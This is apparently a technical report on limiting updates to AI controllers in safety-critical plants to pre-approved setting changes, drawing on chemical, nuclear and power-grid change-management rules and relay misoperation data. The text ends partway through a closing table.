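# Limiting updates to deployed AI in safety-critical control systems to pre-approved parameter changes

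## What can change in an AI system that controls equipment

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. It runs power grids, chemical plants, pipelines, railways and water works, and a fault in it can injure people as well as stop production. Rules for operating dangerous equipment have long let staff make routine adjustments but required a formal review before anyone modifies the system. AI complicates that division because an engineer can move one alarm threshold in an AI system, or can retrain the whole model on new data and end up with a different controller under the same name. One possible rule would allow only adjustments of named quantities in the field, within limits that reviewers approved beforehand, and would either bar retraining or require full approval for it. Whether that is a good rule depends on what the AI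 does in the plant and on exactly what an update changes.

### Where AI sits in a control system

The basic unit of operational technology (OT) is the control loop, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes in its 2023 guide to OT security. A sensor measures a physical property, such as temperature, and sends the reading to a controller. The controller uses the reading and a target value, called the set point, to work out a command. An actuator, such as a valve, a motor or a circuit breaker, carries out the command. The cycle repeats every few milliseconds in some processes and every few minutes in others.

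Engineers usually draw the system in layers, with sensors and actuators at the bottom. Local controllers sit above them, each running one machine or one part of a process. Supervisory systems collect data from many local controllers, display it to operators and pass new set points down. Many dangerous processes also have a safety instrumented system, separate from these layers, that brings the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a limit. Protective relays do a comparable job on a power grid. A relay detects an electrical fault and opens circuit breakers to isolate it, without waiting for the control centre.

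AI now appears in most of these layers, either as advice, where a person reads the model's output and decides what to do, or as direct control, where the output goes straight to a valve or set point. Advice is still much more common in 2026.

Sensors mostly supply data for models that run elsewhere, but smart electricity meters are an exception. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a white paper from Idaho National Laboratory by Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025), describes a plan by the meter company Itron to add processors that can run AI models inside the meter, possibly for local load forecasting and fault detection. Some local controllers also run small pre-trained models to spot anomalies or balance loads, according to CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025).

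Most AI activity is at the supervisory layer. ERCOT, which manages about 90% of the electric load in Texas, uses machine learning to forecast how much charge the grid's batteries hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) also describes a tool in development for finding errors in market prices. Neither the forecasting nor the price checking involves operating a breaker. Uses were similar across US utilities in October 2026, when *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) listed maintenance priorities and demand forecasts among the main applications and reported that outputs nobody could audit were holding back wider use.

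Chemical plants use advisory models too. In November 2026 the company Evonik described a system at its sites in Marl and Antwerp that recommends how to run a plant using the least energy. Its engineers simulated more than a million operating scenarios and trained models to reproduce the results in fractions of a second. The operator sees the recommendation on a dashboard and makes the final decision. Evonik reports that steam consumption per unit of product fell by about 6% in the first applications.

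The best-documented case of direct control is a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials purifies butadiene for synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes. ENEOS and the control-system maker Yokogawa replaced that work with a model trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a score) on a simulator built from plant data. For the first six months after training, operators reviewed the model's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. Then the engineers connected the model to the valves. It ran for 35 days in early 2022 without a manual takeover, and Yokogawa (2023) announced its formal adoption after a field test of almost a year.

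Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that by 2026 the ENEOS model had been in routine service for more than four years, and that steam use in its first year was about 40% below manual control. Yokogawa sponsored that coverage, so the figures are the companies' own, but four years of continuous service suggests more than a demonstration. The case also suggests that the step from advice to control can be short, since much of it consisted of removing the person who typed in the numbers.

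Newer systems are designed to do more of the operator's job. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, October 2024) found no explicit example of generative AI in OT and only limited use of older AI techniques. In June 2026 Honeywell introduced a control platform whose AI agents make recommendations and also take automated decisions when something abnormal happens. It had demonstrated the platform live at a petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi, as reported in Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026). The demonstration was a proof of concept, and the account comes from the companies involved. It is evidence that such agents are reaching real plants, but not yet of how well they work.

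Grid companies have moved more slowly. Stewart and colleagues write that the industry still approaches fully autonomous control with caution, though they count the utility Entergy Louisiana as a success. Its system uses smart-meter data to predict transformer failures and reroute power, and has reportedly prevented 536 outages. The system also sends out repair crews, so it is hard to tell how many of those outages direct control prevented.

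Engineers have the strongest reasons to keep AI out of safety systems. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety, distinguishes AI inside a safety function from conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment. ENEOS chose conventional safeguards. Its model works within rule-based limits, and the plant's existing alarms and interlocks (automatic cut-outs) stay active. But AI can also affect protective equipment indirectly. Stewart and colleagues describe wildfire monitoring in which a model's warning can cut power to a line or adjust its protection settings.

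### Two meanings of "parameter"

Control engineers and machine-learning researchers mean different things by a system's "parameters". When NIST writes that operators "adjust and establish parameters in the controller", it means quantities such as an alarm threshold, a time delay or a gain, which sets how strongly a controller reacts to an error. Each has a name and usually a unit, and an engineer can explain what raising it will do. This report calls such a quantity a setting.

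In machine learning, a parameter is a number inside a model that training adjusts. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple calculations, and its parameters, called weights here, determine how much each input counts at each step. A single weight rarely has an engineering meaning. If someone changed one from 0.31 to 0.35, an engineer would have to run the network to find out how the change affected the valve it controls.

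The meaning of "parameter" determines what a rule about "pre-approved parameter changes" allows. In the control engineer's sense, the rule permits a new threshold and forbids retraining. In the machine-learning sense, it could permit retraining as long as the weights stayed within some range. The rule discussed here concerns settings, so a bounded update is a change to listed settings only, each within limits approved beforehand.

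### Six updates to a reactor controller

For example, a neural network might control the coolant that carries away the heat produced by a chemical reactor. The network receives six readings, including the reactor temperature and the feed rate, and produces two numbers. One is a coolant flow between 40 and 60 litres a minute, which goes directly to the valve. The other is a score between 0 and 1 for the risk of overheating, and an alert sounds in the control room when the score passes 0.80. With two inner layers of 32 units each, the network has 1,346 weights, counting the constant that each unit adds, and only 66 of them are in the last layer.

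The controller can be unsafe even when it keeps the flow within the range of 40 to 60 litres a minute. If the reactor is running hot, 40 may be far too little. So it matters what can change the network's choice within the range. Six kinds of update, ordered by how much they can change, cover most of the ways the network can be altered.

- A. An engineer moves the alert threshold from 0.80 to 0.85, within an approved range of 0.75 to 0.90. One number changes, and it lies outside the network. A score of 0.82 no longer sounds the alert, but the network commands the same flow as before for any given set of readings.

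- B. A technician replaces a temperature sensor, and the new one reads 0.6 °C too high. An engineer refits the offset, a correction that the software adds to each reading before the network receives it, and sets it to −0.6 °C. This is recalibration: it corrects a model's inputs or outputs while the weights stay fixed. It can alter the coolant flow, since it alters an input, but anyone with a reference thermometer can check the new value.

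- C. Engineers fine-tune the last layer on a month of plant data, which means that they train it further and leave the rest alone. The method is attractive because it needs less data and computing than training from scratch. It changes 66 weights and leaves 1,280 as they were. Both outputs pass through the last layer, however, so the flow can change under any conditions, including ones that did not occur that month. July data contains no winter coolant temperatures, yet the new weights will also set the flow in January. The meaning of the risk score can shift as well, so that 0.80 stands for a different level of danger although nobody touched the threshold.

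- D. Engineers retrain all 1,346 weights on an enlarged dataset. The new network has the same inputs, outputs and size as the old one, and nothing else need carry over. Training usually starts from random numbers, so two runs on identical data can produce different weights. The new version may be more accurate on average and still do worse in some rare condition.

- E. Engineers add an input or change the architecture, meaning the arrangement of layers and units. A seventh reading, say from an instrument that analyses the feed, adds 32 weights, and the team has to train the network again to make use of it. The coolant flow now depends on an instrument that the original safety review never considered, and that instrument can fail.

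- F. A supplier replaces a remotely hosted model. In this version of the example the network runs on the supplier's computers, and the plant sends readings out and receives a flow in return. The supplier can substitute an entirely different model overnight while every file on site stays the same. Smaller utilities are the most exposed to this kind of arrangement. Stewart and colleagues note that they often buy products with AI already built in, rely on outside services and lack the bargaining power to have either adjusted.

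Updates A and B change settings, while the other four change the weights or replace the model. The number of weights changed is a poor guide to the risk, because update C changes fewer than 5% of them and can still alter every command the network outputs.

### Four policies

A plant or a regulator could respond to these updates in at least four ways.

The strictest policy is to lock the model. In the narrow sense, a model is locked if its weights do not change after approval, but a policy can also lock the settings, so that all six updates need a new approval. Locking is meant to keep the controller in service the same as the one reviewers tested.

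A bounded-updates-only policy keeps the weights locked but lets staff change listed settings within their limits. Its purpose is to let reviewers examine the whole permitted range of each setting in advance while still allowing the routine adjustments the plant needs.

Pre-approved retraining plans also allow new weights. The regulator approves a description of future changes and the tests that each new version must pass. These plans are meant to deal with drift, a change in the plant, its sensors or its surroundings that makes a model less accurate. Drift can make an old model more dangerous than a well-tested new one.

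The most permissive policy allows any update to the controller but uses a run-time limiter, an independent component that blocks or replaces the controller's unsafe commands. The rationale is that harm comes only from commands that reach the equipment, and that a small, fixed limiter is easier to verify than a network that keeps changing.

| Update | Locked model | Bounded updates only | Pre-approved retraining plan | Free updating behind a limiter |
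|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Alert threshold | New approval | Allowed within limits | Allowed if the plan covers it | Allowed |
| B. Sensor offset | New approval | Allowed if listed and within limits | Allowed if the plan covers it | Allowed |
| C. Fine-tuning the last layer | New approval | New approval | Allowed if it passes the plan's tests | Allowed |
| D. Retraining all weights | New approval | New approval | Allowed if it passes the plan's tests | Allowed |
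| E. New input or architecture | New approval | New approval | New approval unless the plan describes it | Allowed |
| F. Supplier replaces the model | New approval | New approval | New approval unless the plan binds the supplier | Allowed |

Plants can also combine these policies. For example, a limiter is compatible with any rule about weights, and operators who lock their model may still want one.

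## How safety rules separate adjustments from modifications

Chemical and nuclear plants already operate under rules similar to the bounded-updates policy. Engineers and regulators distinguished adjustments from modifications to pipes, valves and conventional software long before anyone proposed retraining a controller.

### Management of change in chemical plants

Management of change is the formal review and authorisation of a modification before anyone makes it. The usual example of why plants need it is the explosion at Flixborough, England, on 1 June 1974. The works there made an ingredient of nylon, using a process that passed hot, pressurised cyclohexane through six reactors in a row. That spring, staff removed the fifth reactor after finding a crack in it. To keep production going, they joined the fourth to the sixth with a temporary pipe. The pipe had two bends, because the reactors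 stood at different heights, and flexible bellows at each end. Nobody calculated how the pressure would push on a bent pipe held by bellows, and the only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. The works engineer had left some months earlier and the company had not replaced him.

The official inquiry concluded that the temporary pipe gave way. The escaping cyclohexane formed a cloud and exploded, killing 28 people. Some engineers later disputed which part failed first, but the plant had run for about two months on a modification that nobody had properly assessed.

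Formal reviews of modifications spread through the industry after Flixborough. In the United States, *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), a rule from the federal workplace-safety regulator OSHA, required them by law. With some exceptions, the rule covers processes that hold more than a listed quantity of a toxic or reactive chemical, or at least 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of flammable gas or liquid.

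The management-of-change paragraph in eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, 29 CFR 1910.119(l), currently requires a written procedure for managing changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and any change to facilities that affects the process. It covers changes of any size and exempts only a "replacement in kind", defined as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification". Swapping a worn pump for another that meets the same specification is exempt, but swapping it for one with a different seal material is not if the specification names the material. A harmful substitution can therefore qualify as a replacement in kind if the specification leaves out the property that matters.

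Before any other change, the procedure has to settle five things:

- the technical basis for the change
- its effect on safety and health
- which operating procedures need rewriting
- how long the change will last
- who must authorise it

At Flixborough, seriously answering the question about technical basis would have required the calculation that nobody did. The question about duration matters because short-term fixes are easy to approve without much scrutiny. Guidance attached to the rule warns that temporary changes "have caused a number of catastrophes" and tend to become permanent unless someone sets a time limit and monitors it.

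Once a change is approved, the employer must inform and train the affected operators, maintenance staff and contractors before the process restarts. It must also update the operating procedures and the process safety information, which is the plant's file of chemical hazards, safe limits, drawings and equipment data. If the modification is significant enough to alter that file, the employer must also carry out a separate review before start-up to check that the construction matches the design and that the training is complete. A team must revalidate the plant's hazard analysis at least every five years, and it relies on these documents, so it can miss changes they leave out.

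The employer authorises its own changes, without the regulator approving each one. The guidance suggests that a checklist reviewed by an authorised person may be enough for a minor, well-understood change. For a complex change, it suggests a hazard evaluation, with approval from the operations, maintenance and safety departments.

### How operating limits free the operator

A plant could not run if every new set point had to go through this process, so the rule requires the employer to document safe upper and lower limits for quantities such as temperature, pressure, flow and composition, and to evaluate what happens outside them. The written operating procedures must include the operating limits, the consequences of exceeding or falling below them, and the steps for returning to them. According to the guidance in eCFR, operators need flexibility to work within the established limits, but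 any operation outside them requires management of change.

Suppose the documented limits for a reactor are 140 °C and 165 °C. An operator can raise the set point from 145 °C to 160 °C without a review. Raising it from 164 °C to 166 °C requires one, even though the change is smaller, because the analysis covered temperatures only up to 165 °C.

This freedom does not extend to every number someone can type into a control screen. The guidance counts "computer program revisions" and changes in alarms and interlocks as equipment changes, so the operator may change the target temperature but not the temperature at which an interlock cuts off the feed. The safety of the set-point range depends partly on the interlock acting at the point assumed in the hazard analysis.

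### Freedom to program in safety systems

Many interlocks run on programmable devices, and the main international standard for them, IEC 61511, classifies programs by how much the user can change. According to the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2016), the standard covers safety instrumented systems from specification and design through operation and maintenance. IEC 61511 is the process industry's version of a longer and more general standard, IEC 61508. Which of the two applies to a program depends on which of three classes of programming language it uses.

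| Language class | What the user can change | Typical example | Standard for the user's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-program | A few settings, such as a measuring range or alarm level | A smart pressure transmitter | IEC 61511 |
| Limited-variability | Settings, and how ready-made functions connect to each other | A safety controller programmed with function blocks | IEC 61511 |
| Full-variability | Anything the computer can execute | Software written in C | IEC 61508-3 |

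IEC 61511 refers anyone who uses a full-variability language to IEC 61508-3, according to the scope statement reproduced on GlobalSpec, an engineering reference site. Kenexis, a process-safety consultancy, says this means moving to more than a hundred pages of mandatory rules.

Suppose a fixed-program safety device must close a valve when the pressure passes 12 bar. An engineer can change the limit to 11 bar but cannot change how the device compares the pressure with the limit. A technician can check the new limit by applying pressures just below and just above it.

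A limited-variability language lets an engineer connect ready-made blocks, for example to close a valve when any two of three pressure sensors read high. Each block has a known behaviour, but the engineer can still connect them wrongly. If the logic requires all three sensors to read high, one dead sensor will stop the valve from closing. Somebody therefore has to review and test the logic as well as the settings.

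A programmer can write the same voting function from scratch in C, but the program might overwrite its own memory or get stuck in a loop, errors that function blocks largely prevent. Testing can cover only a small part of what such a program might do, so the longer standard also requires evidence of how the team specified, wrote and verified the software.

These classes determine how much assurance a program needs during development, but do not authorize anyone to alter it in service. Moving the trip point of a fixed-program device still modifies a safety system and needs a review, though the review can be short because so little can change.

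### Changes at nuclear plants

A US nuclear plant operates under a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), based on a final safety analysis report that describes the plant and shows how it would cope with various accidents. The regulation 10 CFR 50.59 (eCFR, *Changes, tests, and experiments*) determines which changes the plant may approve itself and which need a licence amendment first.

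The plant has to check whether the proposal would alter the technical specifications, which are operating limits and conditions written into the licence. If it would, the plant needs a licence amendment regardless of the effect on safety.

The plant also screens the proposal to see whether it counts as a change. Under the regulation, it does only if it affects a design function, the method of performing or controlling that function, or an evaluation showing that the function will work. Repainting an office doesn't count, but repainting the inside of the reactor containment may, because paint flakes can clog the strainers that emergency cooling water passes through.

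A proposal that survives screening gets a written evaluation against eight criteria. The plant must obtain an amendment beforehand if the change would do any of the following:

1. cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident that the safety report has evaluated
2. cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety will malfunction
3. cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of an evaluated accident
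4. cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such a malfunction
5. create the possibility of a new type of accident
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a result that the report has not evaluated
7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material, such as the metal cladding around the fuel
8. depart from the method of calculation on which the safety analysis relies

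If none of these applies, the plant can make the change without the NRC's approval. It must keep the written evaluation and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. It must also keep records of changes to the facility until the licence ends.

The criterion about calculation methods can require approval even when nothing physical has changed. If operators could choose a more forgiving method, they could make almost any later modification look safe. The regulation therefore lets them switch methods without further approval only if the NRC has already approved the new method for that use, and change an existing method only if the results are conservative or essentially the same.

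The phrase "more than a minimal increase" leaves room for judgement. NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule proposed in July 2026, states that the current criteria date from 1999 and replaced earlier ones that plants had applied inconsistently. The proposed rule would let plants use a numerical test for the criteria on accident frequency and equipment malfunction. *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the NRC's expert Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, gives the thresholds. A change would have to add less than 5 in 10 million to the yearly probability of core damage, and less than 5 in 100 million to the yearly probability of a large early release of radioactivity.

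The proposal also caps the plant's total risk of core damage at 1 in 10,000 a year. The cap is necessary because small increases add up. Even at a plant that started with no risk, 200 changes, each at the single-change limit, would reach the cap.

The proposal would also let plants adopt new calculation methods without individual approval if they follow an NRC-approved validation programme. The NRC's chairman hoped to bring a final rule to the commission around the end of 2026 or early 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The proposal was apparently still pending in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different measure as the first major change to reactor rules completed under the same presidential order.

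### Why a change counts as routine

The chemical, software and nuclear rules use different terms, but all treat a change as routine when an earlier analysis already covers its consequences. The size of a change is a poor guide to whether it is covered. Suppose a nuclear safety analysis assumes that an emergency valve closes within 10 seconds. Slowing the valve from 5 seconds to 9 nearly doubles its closing time but stays within the analysis. Slowing it from 9.9 seconds to 10.1 adds only 0.2 seconds, but engineers have to redo the calculation.

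Replacement in kind also relies on work done in advance, since the original design review covers any part that meets the specification. Fixed-program devices get lighter treatment for the same reason, as their manufacturers can examine in advance the few things that users can alter.

Permission to adjust a setting within documented limits also depends on the plant still matching the hazard analysis. A set point of 160 °C may be safe when the cooling system is new but unsafe once deposits have narrowed its pipes, even though it is still within those limits. This is a good reason to inspect equipment and revisit the analysis even when nobody has proposed a change.

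### How change reviews fail

A change is reviewed only if somebody recognizes it as a change. The managers at Flixborough saw theirs as a plumbing job. A similar failure at the Equilon refinery in Anacortes, Washington, in November 1998 involved no new equipment. A storm cut the power and left a large drum partly full of hot oil residue. The staff could not cool it in the normal way, so they let it stand and later opened it. The residue inside was still hot enough to catch fire in the air, and six workers died. The US Chemical Safety Board used the case to argue that management of change should cover departures from normal procedure as well as new hardware.

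Staffing changes are even easier to miss. Fisher Phillips' *Does OSHA Management of Change Matter If I Don't Run a Refinery*, a law firm article, notes that mergers, budget cuts and reorganisations can require a review if they affect a dangerous process. OSHA explained this in a 2009 memorandum, but the article's author, a lawyer, guesses that fewer than one in ten safety and personnel managers have read it. Someone cutting a maintenance budget may well not think of it as modifying the plant.

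Other reviews identify a risk but have no effect. Before the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005, staff had used the management-of-change process to review a contractors' trailer planned near a processing unit. The review noted how close the trailer would be and called for further analysis, but people moved in before anyone had finished that analysis. All 15 people killed in the explosion were in or near trailers.

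These accidents show how change reviews can break down but not how often they do, since investigators rarely study a review that prevented an accident. They also suggest that reviews are hard to design, because a burdensome review gives people a reason to call their change routine, and a quick one can lead reviewers to sign off without examining the change.

The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards saw a risk of the second kind in the 2026 proposal. The draft guidance gives exact limits for calculated risk, but for safety margins it relies mainly on "documentation and justification" that the plant has maintained them. The committee noted that such justification takes considerable judgement, which NRC staff currently check when reviewing risk-based requests for licence amendments. It supported the proposal overall, but recommended that inspectors audit the first changes that plants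 themselves approve under the new test, and that the guidance be adjusted if the justifications prove weak.

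## How protective relay settings are governed

Protective relays are a good test of how well people can control a system through its settings. Engineers adjust a relay through a few named quantities. North American electricity companies must follow a formal process when they change these quantities, and they also report how often their relays operate incorrectly.

### What a relay setting does

When a tree touches a power line or a conductor falls, a very large current flows into the fault. A relay measures the current and, if it is too high for too long, signals a circuit breaker to open. One common type, the inverse-time overcurrent relay, has two main settings. The pickup current, Is, is the level at which the relay starts timing. The time multiplier setting, TMS, lengthens or shortens the delay before it trips. On a widely used standard curve, the delay in seconds for a fault current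 I is:

t = TMS × 0.14 / ((I/Is)^0.02 − 1)

The delay gets shorter as the current rises, because larger currents do damage faster.

Relays wait before tripping so that a relay closer to the fault can trip first. Suppose one line feeds a second line further from the power station, with a relay at the start of each. A fault on the far line draws current through both relays. The downstream relay, on the far line, should trip first so that customers on the near line keep their power. The upstream relay should trip only if the downstream relay or its breaker fails. Choosing settings that make relays act in the intended order is called coordination.

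In a 2,000 A fault, the downstream relay, with a pickup of 200 A and a TMS of 0.10, trips after 0.297 seconds. The upstream relay, with a pickup of 400 A and a TMS of 0.15, would trip after 0.642 seconds. The 0.345-second margin between them exceeds the company's minimum of 0.30 seconds, which gives the downstream breaker time to interrupt the current and allows for timing errors in both relays.

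Suppose two engineers each want a small change. One wants to raise the downstream TMS to 0.11 so the relay is less likely to trip on the brief surge when large motors start. The other wants to cut the upstream TMS by 5%, to 0.1425, to clear faults near the power station sooner.

| Downstream TMS | Upstream TMS | Margin at 2,000 A | Meets 0.30 s? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.345 s | Yes |
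| 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.315 s | Yes |
| 0.10 | 0.1425 | 0.313 s | Yes |
| 0.11 | 0.1425 | 0.283 s | No |

Each change is acceptable by itself, but together they leave too little time. A fault on the far line might then open both breakers and cut off customers on both lines.

This is a problem for any rule that approves a range for each setting separately. A reviewer has to check the slowest permitted downstream relay against the fastest permitted upstream one. If the upstream TMS may go as low as 0.1425, the downstream TMS can go no higher than about 0.104.

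### The process for changing a setting

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid in the United States and much of Canada. US federal regulators approved its coordination standard, PRC-027-1 (*Coordination of Protection Systems for Performance During Faults*), in 2018. The standard applies to owners of transmission lines and generators, and to local distribution companies that own relays protecting the high-voltage grid. Each owner must have and follow a process for developing new and revised relay settings. NERC sets no minimum size of change, so even moving a relay's time multiplier setting from 0.10 to 0.11 requires the process.

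The process starts with the short-circuit model, a computer model of the network that predicts how much current will flow during a fault. Engineers have to review the model data for the equipment they are studying and update it if necessary. In the example, all the delays depend on the 2,000 A figure. If that figure is out of date, an engineer can do every later calculation correctly and still choose a bad setting.

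Someone must then review the proposed settings before they go into the relay. NERC accepts peer review, an automated checking program or the company's own procedure. It does not prescribe one technical test of good coordination, because companies have different networks, equipment and protection philosophies.

If the equipment connects to another company's, the owner must also send that company the proposed settings. That company must reply, either identifying problems or confirming that it found none, and the owner must check that any problems have been addressed before using the settings. This step would catch the pair of changes in the example if the two relays belonged to different companies and both engineers disclosed their plans. NERC lets the companies leave a coordination problem in place if they agree to do so based on engineering judgement.

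A technician may have to replace a failed relay at short notice, or find during installation that the planned settings don't suit the site. In these cases, NERC does not require the full exchange of proposals and replies beforehand, but the process must provide for telling the neighbour about the revised settings.

The standard also covers settings that nobody has proposed to change. For relays whose settings depend on fault current and must coordinate with others, the owner can either repeat the coordination study at least every six calendar years, or compare present fault currents with a recorded baseline at the same interval and repeat the study only where the current has changed by 15% or more. It can also use a mixture of the two.

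The 15% trigger is a compromise, as the two relays show. Suppose the company has raised the downstream TMS to 0.11, leaving a margin of 0.315 seconds. A new power station then connects nearby and raises the fault current by 14%, to 2,280 A. Both relays now trip faster, but the upstream relay speeds up more, so the margin falls to 0.284 seconds. The relays no longer meet the company's own requirement, even though no setting has changed since the last study and the rise in fault current is below the trigger. A careful company might well do a study when a power station connects, but the periodic comparison would not require one.

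Auditors check compliance mainly through dated records showing that the process exists and that the owner used it. A wrong setting can therefore get through a compliant process if, for example, the reviewer makes the same mistake as the designer. Relay owners have less freedom than they would under a bounded-updates policy. They generally cannot approve a range once and then change a setting freely within it, because each revision needs its own review.

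### Settings that no longer fit the load

Periodic restudy matters because an unchanged setting can become dangerous as the load on a line grows. The blackout of 9 November 1965 started this way. Five 230 kV lines carried power north towards Toronto from the Sir Adam Beck hydroelectric station near Niagara Falls. In 1963 engineers had set a backup relay on each line to trip at about 375 megawatts, which was well below what the line could safely carry but above the load at the time. The load grew over the next two years, and on the evening of the blackout it briefly reached the trip level on one line. The relay disconnected that line even though it had no fault.

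The load moved to the other four lines, whose relays disconnected them within about three seconds. Power that had been flowing to Toronto surged into New York State and broke up the network there. About 30 million people in Ontario and the north-eastern United States lost power, some of them for 13 hours. The first relay operated as set, so a rule against unauthorised changes would not have helped. Someone needed to notice that the setting was out of date and increase it.

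The blackout of 14 August 2003 involved a different kind of relay, the distance relay, which has a similar weakness. It divides the voltage on a line by the current to get the impedance, which falls as a fault gets closer. Engineers usually give it several zones. Zone 1 covers most of the relay's own line and trips without deliberate delay, zone 2 covers the rest of the line with a short delay, and zone 3 reaches well into the lines beyond as a backup, typically with a delay of a second or more.

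A heavily loaded line can look like a distant fault to a zone 3 relay. If the current rises by 50% and the voltage falls by 10%, the measured impedance drops by 40%. The longer the zone's reach, the smaller the drop needed to cause a trip.

In northern Ohio that afternoon, three 345 kV lines sagged into trees and disconnected, and their load shifted to the remaining lines. Shortly after 4 p.m., a zone 3 relay tripped the Sammis–Star line, which had high current and low voltage but no fault. Investigators identified this trip as the point where a local problem became a cascade. Zone 3 relays, and zone 2 relays with a similarly long reach, then tripped more lines in Ohio and Michigan. The disturbance spread faster than operators could respond, and about 50 million people lost power.

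NERC responded with PRC-023, a standard on relay loadability, meaning how much load a line can carry before its relay trips. Under the main criterion, the relay must not trip when the line carries 150% of its highest seasonal four-hour rating with voltage at 85% of normal. A relay on a line rated at 1,000 A must therefore tolerate 1,500 A at that voltage. The owner must still protect the line against all faults, so it cannot comply simply by making the relay insensitive. The standard offers alternative criteria for lines where the main one does not fit.

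PRC-023 sets a numerical limit, whereas PRC-027 sets a process. A relay set to trip below its line's capacity, like those at Beck, would break the limit however well its owner had documented the setting. But engineers still need help applying the limit. *NERC SPCWG Activities Report to ERCOT SPWG* (Ndusorouwa, 2026) describes a document of example calculations that a NERC committee approved in March 2025, and a separate guide to the main requirement that was still awaiting approval in July 2026. The limit also depends on the line's rating, so a compliant relay setting may stop complying if the owner raises the rating, perhaps after fitting better conductors.

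PRC-024 applies the same approach to the relays that protect generators. If many generators disconnect at once when voltage or frequency departs from normal, the grid can collapse. Such disconnections contributed to the blackouts in Britain in 2019 and in Spain and Portugal in 2025. PRC-024 defines how large a departure a generator must ride through, and for how long, before its protection may disconnect it.

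A new version, PRC-024-4, took effect on 1 October 2026. It covers synchronous generators (the large spinning machines in conventional power stations), some older types of wind turbine, and synchronous condensers, which support voltage. Ianni's *Protection System Settings* explains that an owner whose equipment cannot meet the criteria must document the limitation and supply its settings to grid planners within 60 days if they ask.

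A new standard, PRC-029-1, now covers solar farms, batteries and most modern wind turbines, which connect to the grid through power electronics called inverters. It exempts equipment only for hardware limitations, whereas the Texas grid's own rules also allow exemptions for software. Owners had trouble getting manufacturers to design and install the new settings in time, according to Ianni, and regulators were preparing to relax enforcement of some deadlines. So even agreed changes to thousands of settings can depend on a few suppliers. The standard was already being revised before it took effect. Texas RE, the reliability body for the Texas grid, reported that a successor had passed its industry ballot with about 91% approval and was due before NERC's board in August 2026.

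### How often settings are wrong

A protection system misoperates when it fails to operate as intended. It may trip when it should not, trip too slowly or fail to trip at all. Under another standard, PRC-004, the owner of a breaker that has opened generally has 120 days to determine whether its protection misoperated. Once the owner finds the cause, it has 60 days either to develop a correction plan and check whether its other relays have the same problem, or to explain why no correction is possible or worthwhile. Companies separately report the number of misoperations to NERC's MIDAS database every quarter.

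The most detailed recent figures come from WECC, the reliability body for western North America. Its *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025) found that 4.55% of all protection system operations in 2024 were misoperations, the lowest rate in five years. Incorrect settings caused 88 of the 214 misoperations (41%), and relay failures, the next most common cause, accounted for 30.

Settings errors rose by 60% in a year, from 55 to 88, while the overall rate fell. WECC suggests that companies may be struggling to configure new, unfamiliar digital relays, and that experienced engineers are leaving. Both are plausible, but WECC's data do not test either.

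WECC also grouped incorrect settings with errors in relay logic and design, for a total of 104 cases. All involved digital relays, partly because those relays have become so common. In 70 cases, a relay tripped needlessly during a fault elsewhere, which poor coordination tends to cause. Another 25 were needless trips with no fault. Only nine were failures to trip or slow trips.

That imbalance is partly deliberate. Engineers trade dependability, the certainty that a relay will trip when it should, against security, the certainty that it won't trip when it shouldn't. Most favour dependability, because a fault that stays on the system can destroy expensive equipment and forces more distant relays to clear it. An unnecessary trip is usually less harmful, though the 2003 blackout was an exception. WECC's *State of the Interconnection 2025* (2025) attributes most of the 35 reportable grid events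 in 2024 to poor coordination between relay settings.

Incorrect settings caused a smaller share of misoperations further east, in the area covered by ReliabilityFirst, which includes much of the Great Lakes and mid-Atlantic region. Teafatiller's *ReliabilityFirst 2024 Misoperation Performance and Improvement Opportunities* reports 133 misoperations in 1,843 operations, a rate of 7.22%. Relay failures caused 29 of the misoperations. Incorrect settings caused 23, or 17%, which is less than half the western share.

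Settings errors accounted for about 1.9% of all operations in the western region and about 1.2% in ReliabilityFirst, a narrower gap than when they are measured as a share of misoperations. Much of the difference in the shares of misoperations arises because ReliabilityFirst had more misoperations from other causes per operation.

The available figures for 2025 show no clear trend across regions. The four quarterly issues of WECC's *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026) for that year add up to 172 misoperations in 4,079 operations. Incorrect settings caused 70 of the misoperations, which would be a fall from 88, with the share unchanged at 41%. But these totals could change, because companies revise their reports. WECC's *Rate of Protection System Misoperations* first gave 54 misoperations for the third quarter of 2024, and the later annual report gives 59.

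MRO's *2026 Regional Summer Assessment* (2026) covers a central region from the Canadian prairies to the southern United States. It gives a misoperation rate of 6.3% for 2025 and attributes 24% of that summer's misoperations to incorrect settings. In Texas the rate rose from 4.6% to 6.0%, according to Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance for the Texas Interconnection* (2026). Settings, logic and design errors made up about a quarter of the Texas total. The assessment describes settings errors as stable in one passage and increasing in another, so it gives little indication of the trend.

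| Region and year | Operations | Misoperations | Rate | Share from incorrect settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West, 2024 | about 4,700 | 214 | 4.55% | 41% |
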